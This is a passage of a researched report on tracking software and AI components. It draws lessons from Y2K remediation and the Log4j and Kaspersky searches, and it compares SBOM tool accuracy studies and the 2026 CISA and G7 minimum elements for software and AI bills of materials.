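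It could be hard to guess from the type of equipment how serious a failure would be. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. If Heathrow had followed a general rule that lifts mattered less than computers, it would have saved money but exposed itself to one of its largest risks. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had a more useful method for the connections between its systems. It listed and analysed them, ranked them by risk, then tested the high-risk ones and those with outside partners.

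Organisations that shared their results could also save others from repeating the search. The Food and Drug Administration's public website on whether medical devices were compliant received about 317,000 inquiries between April 1998 and September 1999. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that detailed databases helped people who had to check a specific device. Databases about whole organisations, such as airports, were usually no better than public information and sometimes less accurate.

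### Was the spending necessary?

The Senate committee judged that the effort was justified and the spending necessary. It relied on what witnesses and researchers had told it in 1998 and early 1999, when the risk of doing nothing seemed too great. Deseret News reported that the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, called the spending "very much worth it".

The Australian economist John Quiggin disagreed, arguing in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. His main evidence, given in the blog post *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), is that countries that did almost nothing were unaffected, while Australia had spent $12 billion. He thought English-speaking countries had been too quick to reject "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only after they break. *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, in the Canberra Times,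 gives his explanation that governments lean towards defensive policies that protect them from blame. The Air Force officers who would not accept any risk that somebody could name fit this description well.

We would expect a quiet New Year if the repairs had worked, but also if there had been little to repair, so it can't show that the committee was right. The committee was judging what a sensible person would have done in 1998, and a sensible precaution can still turn out to be mostly wasted.

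Quiggin's comparison between countries is better evidence, at least against the most alarming forecasts, because a government can keep quiet about a faulty payroll but would struggle to hide a national power cut. The committee found the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

Defenders of the spending replied that the countries that spent little also had fewer computers. The International Y2K Cooperation Center tried to allow for this with an index that adjusted each country's spending for its number of automated systems. The index still ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The center said this was partly because countries that depended more on computers spent proportionately more on them. That seems a weak explanation for so large a gap, since the index already accounted for the number of systems.

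A better reply is that many low-spending countries started late, when repairs cost cents per line instead of dollars and others had already found out which equipment was safe. A fall from $1 to 5 cents per line would by itself explain a 20-to-1 difference in spending. The late starters did well partly because early starters had paid for the tools and testing. If every country had waited, there would have been much less to borrow, and as Thomas points out, Y2K was unusual because so many systems could fail at the same time. There would have been too few programmers to repair them all quickly.

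The low-spending countries were also affected to some extent. Some had made large repairs in the last two months of 1999, and some had set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Bennett said the committee knew of failures abroad that people had later denied out of embarrassment. The committee listed malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France and computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain. These figures show that a country could have many failures and still have a quiet New Year. They can't show that British preparations prevented two thirds of the failures, because they cover different kinds of firm.

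That supports Quiggin's case for fixing on failure, at least in small firms. *Y2K*, which Quiggin wrote 25 years after the event, mentions an American report that praised the overall programme but concluded that small businesses had been right to wait. Waiting works when a failure is obvious, people can manage without the system for a while, and somebody is available to fix it. A shop whose till stops working meets the first two conditions. At a power station in Kazakhstan that had no money to replace its faulty systems, staff had to control 250 devices by hand at each generating unit, which they managed with "certain difficulties".

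The Sheffield program kept running and producing plausible results for almost five months, and no later repair could undo the harm to the women who had relied on them. This is the best argument against waiting, and it applies to any system whose mistakes look like ordinary output. It is a much weaker argument for searching traffic lights and photocopiers. Spending on business software and on calculations that nobody could check by eye was probably worthwhile, but much of the spending on the search for embedded chips probably was not. Nobody can quantify that split because, as Quiggin notes, there was almost no peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

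### After the deadline

Before Y2K, no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology, according to the chair of the President's Y2K council. By September 2000, many agencies valued their new inventories. The Environmental Protection Agency had a current list of its hardware, software and licences, and could see for the first time what each part of the organisation owned. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had reused its map of systems and connections in several other projects.

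This account, from GAO, is more positive than the one from the Air Force, whose inventory began to go out of date within weeks. But it relies on what agencies said about themselves, which GAO did not check, and September 2000 was early to judge. A more promising sign is that some agencies had changed how they controlled alterations to their systems, since an inventory is more likely to stay accurate if every change has to be recorded. The State Department, for example, now had plans that covered change requests, approvals and version numbers.

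The organisations that had kept pressing for Y2K repairs soon closed. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to do the same the next day. Some repairs still needed attention, particularly those that used windowing, which left years stored as two digits.

Windowing was popular because rewriting every date was slow. Archives of IT, a British history project, cites estimates that one programmer could correct about 100,000 lines of code a year and that General Motors had 2 billion lines. At that rate the company would have needed 20,000 programmer-years. But every window has an end, called the pivot year. If a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, it reads 20 as 1920, and the old fault returns in January 2020. A window that runs to 49 works until 2050.

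The Senate committee's final report warned about pivot years and said that organisations would have to replace temporary repairs with permanent ones. They would need a record of which programs used windows and when each window ended. They would have to keep this record for 20 years or more, long after most of the people who wrote the repairs had left. An organisation that stopped maintaining its inventory would have to start searching again.

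### How a faulty model differs

People who searched for Y2K faults knew to scan code for dates and could ignore programs that had none. An AI model may have a fault that nobody has discovered, so an institution has to decide what to record without knowing which details will matter. If the Air Force had listed its systems in 1985 without being asked about dates, it could not have counted on that list to help with Y2K.

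The International Y2K Cooperation Center attributed the work's urgency to the problem's "clear-cut nature and unyielding deadline". Because the date was known, emergency centres across the federal government were staffed on 1 January, a Saturday, and agencies used the weekend to test their systems before most offices reopened. An AI model's provider might discover a dangerous fault at any time, with no extra staff on hand. It is also harder to keep people interested in an inventory when nobody knows when they will need it.

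Testing is less conclusive for models than it was for Y2K. A program that passed a Y2K test would normally give the same answer next time. A language model may misbehave only in response to certain requests, and a tester could try thousands without finding one. A good result also applies only to the version tested. If a supplier replaces the model in its product without telling customers, a hospital may be relying on a test of a model it no longer uses. Even without these difficulties, the Sheffield laboratory missed a well-known fault in a simple calculation that nobody had changed since the test.

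AI models should be easier to deal with than Y2K software in one respect. The Senate committee cited an estimate of 36 million programs worldwide, written in more than 500 programming languages, and each faulty program needed its own repair. But thousands of organisations may use the same version of an AI model. Once one finds a fault, the others know what to search for, as the operators in Tasmania did. If the model runs on its provider's computers, the provider can withdraw it from everyone at once, much as the card companies cut off merchants with old software, but it cannot withdraw downloaded copies.

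## How complete software component lists are

During Y2K, customers wrote to manufacturers to ask whether their products were safe, and some never got an answer. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a supplier's machine-readable list of its product's components, should make such letters unnecessary. When a component turns out to be faulty, as the logging program Log4j did in 2021, the customer can search these lists instead of asking every supplier. Ordinary software should be easier to track than AI models, because most of its components have names and version numbers in public catalogues.

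For an invented program that writes clinic letters, an SBOM might contain:

```
clinic-letters 2.1   needs   report-maker 4.0
report-maker 4.0     needs   date-reader 1.3
date-reader 1.3      needs   nothing else
```

The program's developers chose report-maker, a direct dependency, but they may never have heard of date-reader, an indirect dependency that came with it. If date-reader has a dangerous fault, a list of direct dependencies won't show that the program contains date-reader. *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that about 74% of the dependencies in the Python projects it examined were indirect.

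### Where the entries come from

Most tools build the list from files in the source code. Developers declare the packages they want, called direct dependencies, in a *manifest*, which often allows a range of versions, such as "report-maker, 4.0 or later". A package manager, the program that downloads the packages, works out the indirect dependencies. It can save the exact version of every package it chose in a *lockfile*. Lockfiles make the list easy to build, but many projects don't have one. Yu and colleagues found that 93% of Python projects, 56% of Rust projects and 47% of JavaScript projects had a manifest but no lockfile.

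This method also misses code that a developer copied from somewhere else, because nobody declared it. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study in which 12.3% of the lines of code on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, were copied and pasted in 2024. Some of those lines were presumably copied within the same project, so the share from outside would be lower.

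A supplier can instead record components during the build, when a compiler turns the source code into a finished program. This catches components that the compiler takes from the machine it runs on, which may not appear in any manifest. It misses plug-ins that the program loads later, and it still can't distinguish copied code from the supplier's own. Customers usually can't use this method because they don't have the source code.

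They can still analyse the finished program. *TAIBOM* describes tools that search it for embedded package data, strings of text and other traces of known components. A hospital could use these tools without the supplier's help, but would miss components that left no recognisable trace. It would also miss plug-ins unless someone examined the program while it was running.

Reichmann and colleagues tested five popular tools on programs in six languages, with components that entered in known ways. The tools were good at finding packages that came through a package manager, but they missed almost all components that entered during the build or while the program was running.

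The tools' developers also had no agreed definition of a component. According to Reichmann and colleagues, a remote service that a program calls counts as a component under the 2021 US executive order on cybersecurity, but not under guidance from Germany's cybersecurity agency. A hosted AI model is such a service. The researchers' own definition covers outside code that suppliers ship with a product or that runs as part of it, which seems to exclude hosted models.

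### What the list should contain

In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set seven minimum fields for a software bill of materials (SBOM). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations replaced them on 29 July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 fields, ten of them new.

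| What the field describes | Carried over from 2021 | New in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each component | Name, version, producer, identifiers, dependency relationship | Licence, hash value, hash algorithm |
| The SBOM itself | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, format name, format version, tool name, tool version, SBOM version, generation context |

A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so a hospital could use it to recognise a component that someone had renamed. The generation context records whether the author made the list before, during or after the build, which gives a clue to what the list omits.

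The producer field used to be called "supplier", which people found ambiguous when one company wrote a component and another distributed it. During an incident, this field would help a hospital decide whom to call. But *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) found that three widely used tools left the supplier field empty for every component. Only one of the three included hashes.

CISA's new version also asks for all components, including indirect dependencies, whereas the 2021 version asked only for direct ones. Authors must now distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. If a component with a newly discovered fault isn't on a product's list, a customer should be able to conclude that the fault doesn't affect the product. This is the most demanding rule in the document, because one missing entry could falsely reassure the customer.

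The minimum fields also apply to online services and AI, but CISA leaves open what else those lists should contain. Online services change so often that a new list for every change might overwhelm both the provider and the customer. Customers could instead request a current snapshot through a programming interface. For AI, CISA acknowledges that the fields may not capture every component, but it adds no further fields and refers readers to separate G7 guidance. A supplier could therefore fill in all 17 fields for its software packages without mentioning the hosted model that its product calls.

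### Several tools, one project

Yu and colleagues compared the component lists that four tools produced for 7,876 open-source projects in nine programming languages. The tools were Syft, Trivy, one from Microsoft and one built into GitHub. For most projects, any two of the lists had little in common, so at least some of the tools must have made mistakes or followed different rules.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six tools that list software components on 3,287 projects. They compared the tools in pairs, counting matching entries as a share of the longer list. On average, two tools agreed on 8% of entries for projects in C and C++, 13% for Java and 10% for Python. One tool, ScanCode, listed almost no dependencies, but leaving it out raises the averages only to 10%, 16% and 13%. Some pairs agreed much more often, such as Syft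 and cdxgen, which matched on 64% of entries for Java.

A year later, the researchers repeated the test with newer versions of the tools, and the averages were no better. On average, only about half of the entries matched those from the same tool's earlier version, so a hospital that updated its tool could see much of its inventory change even though its software had stayed the same. These results cast doubt on CISA's reason for dropping its 2021 rule on tolerating mistakes, which was that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate".

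When two lists differ, we can't tell which is wrong without knowing the true dependencies. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on 10,000 projects. For 600 of those projects, they worked out the true dependencies, mostly by having package managers resolve them. The table compares their Python results with those of the two other studies, giving the share of true dependencies that each tool found.

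| Tool | Yu and colleagues: correct name and version | Bhuiyan and colleagues: correct name | Bhuiyan and colleagues: correct name and version (estimate) | Wang and colleagues: correct name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 8% | 57% | 12% | 59% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 66% | 46% | 24% |
| Syft | 10% | 34% | 11% | 12% |
| Trivy | 10% | 32% | 9% | Not tested |

The estimate multiplies the share of components found by the share of those that had the right version. It is rough because both figures are averages across projects. Even so, it explains most of the apparent conflict over GitHub's tool, which found more than half of the components but usually got their versions wrong. The disagreement over Microsoft's tool is harder to explain. The studies used different versions of the tool, and Wang and colleagues checked results against component lists they made by hand for 100 projects, using both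 declarations and the code. Their figure for GitHub covers only the 36 of those projects where GitHub's tool produced a usable list.

Version numbers matter because a vulnerability often affects only some versions of a component. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up setuptools, a common Python package, in a public vulnerability database. They found two vulnerabilities for version 77.0.3, but six when they didn't specify a version. A hospital whose component list left out the version would have to find out which of the six applied.

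The best tool also depends on the programming language. In the same study, Microsoft's tool found 98% of the components in Java projects, while GitHub's found 38%. For JavaScript, GitHub's tool was slightly better, with 87% against 80%. A hospital's suppliers write software in many languages, so even if each supplier picked a reputable tool, some lists could be much more complete than others.

### Why the lists differ

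Much of the disagreement comes from choices that the tools' developers made. Prado and colleagues studied these choices on 3,326 JavaScript and Rust projects, checking the tools' lists against the projects' lockfiles. Syft listed all the packages in Rust projects but only 44% of those in JavaScript projects. Trivy listed 84% in Rust and 33% in JavaScript, and cdxgen listed about 99% in both.

Syft and Trivy did badly on JavaScript largely because they left out *development dependencies*, the packages that programmers use to build or test a product but that usually don't end up in it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages. Such a list would suit a hospital that wants to know what is running on its wards, but not a supplier that fears an attacker has tampered with its testing tools.

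But Syft did not apply this rule consistently. It included development packages in projects that used two other package managers, so anyone reading its lists would have to know about these exceptions. Some other choices are harder to defend. For example, cdxgen ignored any lockfile in a folder named "examples".

When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, both Syft and Trivy produced empty lists. A customer who received an empty list and followed CISA's rule would conclude that no newly discovered fault affected the product. A list that omitted only half of the components would be harder to recognize as incomplete.

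*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) proposes generating SBOMs only from lockfiles. For projects without one, Yu and colleagues recommend having the package manager simulate an installation and record what it would download. This should work well for a product that is about to ship, but for one that shipped last year, the simulation might record newer versions than the customer has.

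The results for cdxgen on JavaScript and Microsoft's tool on Java suggest that a supplier can list nearly all of its declared packages if it chooses the right tool and keeps the right files. But the reference lists in those tests contained only packages tracked by a package manager, so a tool that scored 99% could still have missed copied code, additions by the compiler and every plug-in.

The tests also used popular open-source projects, and most of the tools were free. *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) found that proprietary tools support more uses than open-source ones, but this doesn't show that their lists are more accurate.

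### Lists that nobody makes or reads

A supplier may produce an inaccurate SBOM or none at all, and a customer who receives a good one may never look at it.

It is hard to say how many suppliers produce software bills of materials (SBOMs). Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing SBOMs or planning to, but that figure includes organisations that only had plans, which would not help in an emergency. Bhuiyan and colleagues report that Xia and colleagues found limited adoption when they interviewed and surveyed software professionals. The projects that did produce SBOMs did not agree on what to put in them.

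When Wang and colleagues requested component lists from GitHub's tool, about a quarter of the files came back empty because the projects' owners had switched off the feature the tool relies on.

The evidence that lists go unread is weaker. Xia and colleagues found that the tools for using SBOMs had significant limitations. Stalnaker and colleagues identified 12 challenges, including poor tools and difficulty fitting SBOMs into existing work. In another Linux Foundation survey, many of the 412 organisations were unsure how to produce or use the lists. All three accounts come from Bhuiyan and colleagues. They make it likely that many lists go unread, but there seems to be no good count of the buyers who load SBOMs into a searchable system.

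A buyer who does load them may still get an unreliable answer. O'Donoghue, Boles and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Generation on Vulnerability Detection*, analysed the same software repeatedly, changing only the tool and format used to list its components, and found that the number of reported vulnerabilities varied widely. The number also depends on the program that reads the list. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes a comparison of two such programs in which Trivy reported 309,022 vulnerabilities and Grype reported 43,553. The smaller number isn't necessarily more accurate, since a program can report too few vulnerabilities as well as too many.

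Tools can also list the same package under different names. Java packages have two-part names, which Microsoft's tool joins with a dot and Trivy with a colon, while Syft gives only the second part. A search for one exact form would miss the others. In one JavaScript project, Prado and colleagues found a package that the developers had installed under a different package's name. Syft listed its real name, and the other two tools listed the other package's name. A derivative AI model that kept its parent's name could cause the same confusion.

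### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, as CISA notes. The requirement takes effect in December 2027, according to Prado and colleagues. It should reduce the number of products without a list. But a list in a manufacturer's documentation won't help a hospital during an incident unless the hospital can get a copy and search it.

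In the United States, the executive order of May 2021 introduced SBOMs into federal software purchasing. CISA's 2026 fields are a standard for what suppliers should produce and buyers should request, but CISA says they create no new requirements. A hospital that wants such a list would therefore do best to require it in the contract.

Legally requiring manufacturers to provide component lists will not make the lists comparable. The two main SBOM formats specify in detail how to describe a component, but Prado and colleagues point out that they don't precisely define which components to include. Two manufacturers could scan identical code with different tools, submit very different lists and both believe they had complied.

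## Emergency searches for Log4j and Kaspersky software

Suppliers' component lists should let an organisation find a named piece of software quickly. American institutions have twice had to do this on a large scale with little help from such lists. In September 2017 the government ordered its civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, and in December 2021 organisations worldwide had to find Log4j. Neither search came with the years of warning that institutions had before Y2K, so both are closer to the search that would follow if a provider suddenly announced that an AI model was unsafe.

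### A logging program inside other programs

Log4j is a free Java program that records what a system is doing, such as who has tried to log in. In 2013 the volunteers who maintain it accepted a feature that let Log4j look up information on other computers while it wrote a log entry. Log4j didn't properly check these lookups. If an attacker typed a certain kind of text into a login box and the website recorded it, Log4j could fetch a program from the attacker's computer and run it, even if the attacker had no password.

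Many organisations ran Log4j without choosing it, because products they had bought depended on it indirectly. By mid-December 2021 almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on Log4j, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The board, a panel of US officials and security executives, found that common scanning methods worked poorly because Log4j was so often embedded in other software. Java programs usually come as archive files, which can contain further archives, so a scanner had to open every layer. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports the volunteers who maintain Log4j, could not tell anyone where to look because it doesn't know who uses its software.

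| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reports the fault privately to Apache |
| 5 December | Apache's developers add a fix to the public source code |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company describes the fault on social media, and attacks spread |
| 10 December | Apache releases the repaired version, 2.15.0 |
| 13 December | CISA opens a public list of affected products |
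| 14 December | Apache discloses another fault, which version 2.16.0 repairs |
| 17 December | CISA gives civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with Log4j |
| 18 December | Apache discloses another fault, which version 2.17.0 repairs |
| 28 December | Apache discloses another fault, which version 2.17.1 repairs |

An organisation that upgraded every copy of Log4j on 10 December might have had to return to them three times before the new year, and an entry marked only "Log4j: fixed" would have been misleading within four days. The organisation could return to the copies quickly only if it had recorded each one's location and current version.

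Organisations searched with scanning tools and with scripts from suppliers or their own staff, and some had their penetration testers (staff who try to break into their own organisation's systems) look by hand. Attackers were searching too. Five days after the Log4j fault became public, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it. Many organisations couldn't tell attackers from researchers who were scanning the internet to help.

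Where a supplier had no upgrade ready, security staff blocked suspicious requests at the edge of the network, disconnected affected systems, or stopped them from contacting outside computers. Filtering at the edge also gave some protection to copies of Log4j that nobody had found yet.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had good processes for managing their equipment and software. Few organisations could respond this way at the speed required. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The board doesn't separate the hours spent searching from those spent on repairs, and it has no figures for how long organisations took to locate their copies. Its conclusion about inventories therefore depends on what people said in interviews, though an organisation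 probably couldn't have responded quickly without knowing where to look.

The board also spoke to groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, and none reported having used one to find a vulnerable copy of Log4j. The board blamed inconsistent fields, missing version numbers and a lack of software that could read the lists automatically. But SBOMs had also had little time to come into use, since the executive order that brought them into federal purchasing was only seven months old when the search began. The board still wanted suppliers to provide them. It also recommended that the government, which had no central inventory of all software across federal agencies, study whether to create one.

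Regulators seem to have sped up some of the work. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission threatened legal action against companies that failed to protect consumers' data from Log4j, and the board heard anecdotally that the threat prompted many repairs.

By July 2022 many organisations had still not repaired all their copies. The board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". Some of these may be newly acquired, since an organisation that has removed every copy can get another in software it buys later. The forecast is difficult to check because nobody can count the copies directly without a list of users.

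The board was surprised to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. But many organisations didn't record attacks on Log4j, and few had to report them. The board also had only 90 days for its review and could not reach some sectors, including makers of medical devices. Hospitals therefore can't learn from the review how the search went in medical devices, which had taken up so much time during Y2K.

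### The order to remove Kaspersky

Antivirus software needs access to most of the files on a computer. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) feared that Russian intelligence could exploit this, because some of Kaspersky's officials had ties to it and Russian law could compel the company to help. DHS's *Removal of Kaspersky-branded Products*, a directive of 13 September 2017, gave civilian agencies a timetable:

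- Within 30 days, they had to report which Kaspersky products they had, on how many devices, and how they had searched.
- Within 60 days, they had to send DHS a plan for removing the products, with any replacements, costs and likely difficulties.
- At 90 days, they had to start carrying out the plan, and then report every 30 days until they had finished.

It was sensible to ask how each agency had searched, because "none found" is stronger evidence from an agency that scanned its computers than from one that checked its invoices.

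Jeanette Manfra, the DHS official in charge of cybersecurity, gave the first results to Congress on 14 November. According to the hearing transcript, *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018), 96 of 102 agencies had reported, and about 15% of those, or roughly 14, had found Kaspersky products. The other six were very small, some with six to ten staff, and didn't have the tools to search. DHS helped them scan their systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *US Govt Moves to Final Phase of Kaspersky Anti-Virus Ban*. Manfra would not name them in public, partly because an attacker might then know where to look.

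Most of these agencies probably never chose to buy Kaspersky's software. Manfra believed that it had usually come with something else, such as a new computer with antivirus software preinstalled. NASA found a small number of such machines between 2013 and August 2017, although its procurement office had no record of paying for any Kaspersky product. NASA removed the software whenever it found it, and reported in October that none remained. The agency had more than 160,000 components, and its chief information officer, Renee Wynn, said it had only a fragmented view of them until it began to install monitoring tools from a DHS programme.

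DHS could also watch network traffic for computers that contacted Kaspersky's internet addresses, which could reveal copies that an agency had missed. This was less help with contractors, because the directive covered only those of their systems used on an agency's behalf. Each agency had to tell DHS which systems those were, and Manfra could not say that DHS knew about every contractor. In May 2018, The Washington Times (2018) reported that the agencies had finished removing the software but that contractors and other outside providers were still doing so.

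Most agencies answered within two months of DHS telling them to look. But Manfra had known of concerns about Kaspersky since about 2014. Agencies that received classified briefings could largely act on them, while many civilian agencies had no way to use classified information when deciding what to buy and began a systematic search only when DHS issued a public order. Even an organisation with a perfect inventory would have lost the same three years if nobody had told it what to search for.

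By April 2018, all the civilian agencies had told DHS that they had removed Kaspersky's products or had never had any. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) looked more closely at 12 of the larger agencies. Ten had reported finding no Kaspersky products, and the other two had removed what they found by 6 December 2017, a week before agencies were due to start removal. But CISA, which is part of DHS, had relied on the agencies' reports without checking them independently. Its officials told GAO that they had no automated way to check inside agencies' networks and too few people to do it by hand. This seems to conflict with Manfra's account of sensors inside those networks, unless the sensors covered too little to confirm that an agency had no Kaspersky products left.

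Troy Newman, a cybersecurity consultant, told members of Congress that uninstalling Kaspersky software could leave pieces behind, and that agencies should eventually replace the hard drives.

### Kaspersky code in other companies' products

The directive covered Kaspersky-branded products, and DHS explicitly excluded Kaspersky code in other companies' products. An agency could therefore truthfully report that it had no Kaspersky products even if its firewall ran Kaspersky code. Congress went further in December 2017 and banned federal agencies from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided, even in part. Agencies had until October 2018 to comply.

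This search was much harder. The Daily Beast's *US Government Can't Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks* describes several parts of the government that had Kaspersky code deep inside routers, firewalls and other hardware, and nobody was certain how to remove it. Although a customer can uninstall an antivirus program, they usually can't remove one company's code from another company's firewall. One official expected the work to take "way longer than a year" and complained that Congress had provided no money to replace the devices.

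Two years after the ban, outside researchers still saw traffic between government networks and Kaspersky's servers, according to Forbes' *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban*. They thought some employees might have brought in the software themselves, but that most of it was inside products other companies sold under their own names. The traffic is good evidence that something was still running, but it doesn't show which product was responsible, so it can't confirm their explanation.

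### How the two searches compare

| | Log4j | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|
| Time to locate | Not measured; the whole response often took weeks or months | 96 of 102 agencies had reported within about two months |
| Share of copies found early | Unknown | Unknown |
| How long copies remained | Perhaps a decade or longer, by the board's forecast | About seven months for branded products, by agencies' own account; at least two years for some software, judging by traffic |
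| Who did the finding | Each organisation's own staff, with help from suppliers, researchers and CISA | Agencies' own staff and DHS, and later outside researchers |

The Kaspersky search looks much faster, but the task was easier. DHS gave about a hundred agencies a list of ten kinds of Kaspersky-branded products and services. When Congress asked about code inside other products, the search started to resemble the Log4j search, in which customers had to wait for their suppliers to investigate. The deadline probably mattered less than the number of companies between the customer and the code.

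We can't calculate what share of copies either search found. By November 2017, 94% of agencies had answered DHS about Kaspersky software, but that response rate doesn't measure how many copies they had missed. For Log4j, there isn't even a list of the organisations that should have answered.

Both searches were possible because the software left a trace that a machine could recognise. The faulty part of Log4j was in a file called JndiLookup.class. Searchers could look for that name or for the file's hash, and some organisations deleted the file. A tester could also send a server a harmless version of the attack and see whether the server contacted the tester's computer. Kaspersky's antivirus programs had known names and contacted known addresses. An organisation could therefore scan for either without asking its suppliers what they had used, although it might still need the suppliers to repair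 what it found.

A hosted AI model does not meet this condition, because it runs on someone else's computers and leaves no model file on the customer's. Network traffic also helps less, because a supplier's server calls the model from the supplier's own network, whereas Kaspersky code in a firewall contacted Kaspersky from inside the customer's network. The hospital therefore has to ask the supplier.

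Unlike Apache, the provider of a hosted model has a list of its direct customers and could warn them all within hours. Open-weight models are more like Log4j, because a scanner can find the file. But a search by hash would miss a fine-tuned or compressed copy, since any change to the file changes the hash.

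## Bills of materials for AI and how complete they are

A supplier could answer the hospital's question in advance by listing the models in its product. An ordinary software bill of materials is unlikely to list them. If the product uses a hosted model, its code may contain only a network address and the name of the model it requests. The bill of materials might include the provider's software kit, which sends the requests, but one kit can usually call many models. Adding the model's name would help only as long as that name refers to the same model.

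### Names that change their meaning

Google offers its Gemini models under several kinds of name. A stable name, such as gemini-3.5-flash, points to a specific model that usually doesn't change. The name gemini-flash-latest points to the newest release, even an experimental one, and Google switches it with every release after giving two weeks' notice by email. A supplier that uses this name can end up with a different model in its product without changing its code, and the hospital would hear about it only if the supplier passed on the email.

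Some names can switch to a new model version even though they don't include the word "latest". The name gemini-1.5-pro was an alias for gemini-1.5-pro-002, and Google Cloud's *Model versions* explains that such aliases switch automatically when a new stable version comes out. Nobody could tell from the names that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version while claude-sonnet-4-6 is the permanent name of one fixed model, as Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains. Short names in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also switch versions over time, so users who want a particular version have to set its full name.

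Anthropic doesn't alter the trained parameters behind a permanent model name, but it may update the safety filters and other software around the model, which occasionally changes the answers slightly.

Providers also seem to make changes without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach a model, at ten providers for more than four months. It sent each endpoint hourly requests and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words, since a sudden shift in these suggests that something has changed. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints (about 15%), at seven of the ten providers. Some of the 37 may be false alarms, because the study had no list of real changes to check against, and it may have missed other changes because it ignored small shifts.

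Only some providers release these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model's ordinary answers, costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and was tried on 131 endpoints. A supplier could use such a test to learn that its entry for a hosted model might be out of date, but would still have to ask the provider what had changed.

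A product's behavior can also change while its model stays the same. A customer-service product, for example, sends the model standing instructions, passages retrieved from the company's help pages, and a list of tools, such as one that issues refunds. Editing the instructions or the help pages may change the answers without changing the model's version number.

### What the G7 agencies ask for

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Experts from the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies had worked on it with the European Commission since August 2025. It lists 50 fields in seven groups, which suppliers would fill in in addition to the fields for ordinary software.

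The agencies don't divide these fields between buyers and developers. The table gives a rough division for a hospital that has bought a product built on a hosted model.

| Group | Fields | What the hospital could fill in alone | What it would have to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Author, date, format and tool | How the components depend on one another |
| The whole system | 9 | Name, producer, area of use and usually version | Components, the route the data takes and what happens to it |
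| Models | 13 | Producer, licence and public documents, once it knows which model it is | Name and version, from the supplier; training methods and parent model, from the developer |
| Datasets | 10 | Details of any data it provided | Almost everything about the training data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Anything that runs on its own computers | The supplier's software and hardware |
| Security | 4 | Its own access controls and links to published policies | Input filters, protective training and certificates |
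| Performance | 2 | Uptime and response time | Results of security tests |

The hospital could therefore describe the product fairly well from the outside, but it would need the supplier to name the model. It could then look up some of the remaining details. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a 2024 trial at a large multinational software company, where staff tried to fill in records for other companies' models automatically, using public websites and programming interfaces such as Hugging Face's. They filled in 40% of the fields.

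The G7 agencies allow some gaps. Whoever writes the list should enter "unknown" for the version number if the producer gives none, and for the hash if they have no access to the model's file. A supplier that uses a hosted model never has that access, so the customer has to rely on names.

A supplier can record a model's parent either as a dependency relationship, which covers components derived from others, or in the model's general description. A program that looks for derivatives of a faulty model would have to check both places and interpret the free text in the description.

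None of the 50 fields records the product's standing instructions. The agencies considered a field for how much the system can decide or do by itself. They thought it could help people judge the damage a compromised system might cause, particularly with agents, but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy in different ways, including through safety rules. A security team would want to know how much the system can do by itself early in an incident, and will have to find that out elsewhere.

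The agencies say the fields are voluntary and create no legal requirements. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), expects them to matter anyway, because customers may copy them into contracts and security questionnaires. The fields also overlap with the technical documents that the European Union's AI Act will require from providers of high-risk systems. American law already requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to submit an ordinary SBOM before they can sell a new device, and the Food and Drug Administration may refuse an application if the SBOM is deficient. That requirement covers software components, so a manufacturer could comply without giving the further model details the G7 agencies want.

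### A sample record

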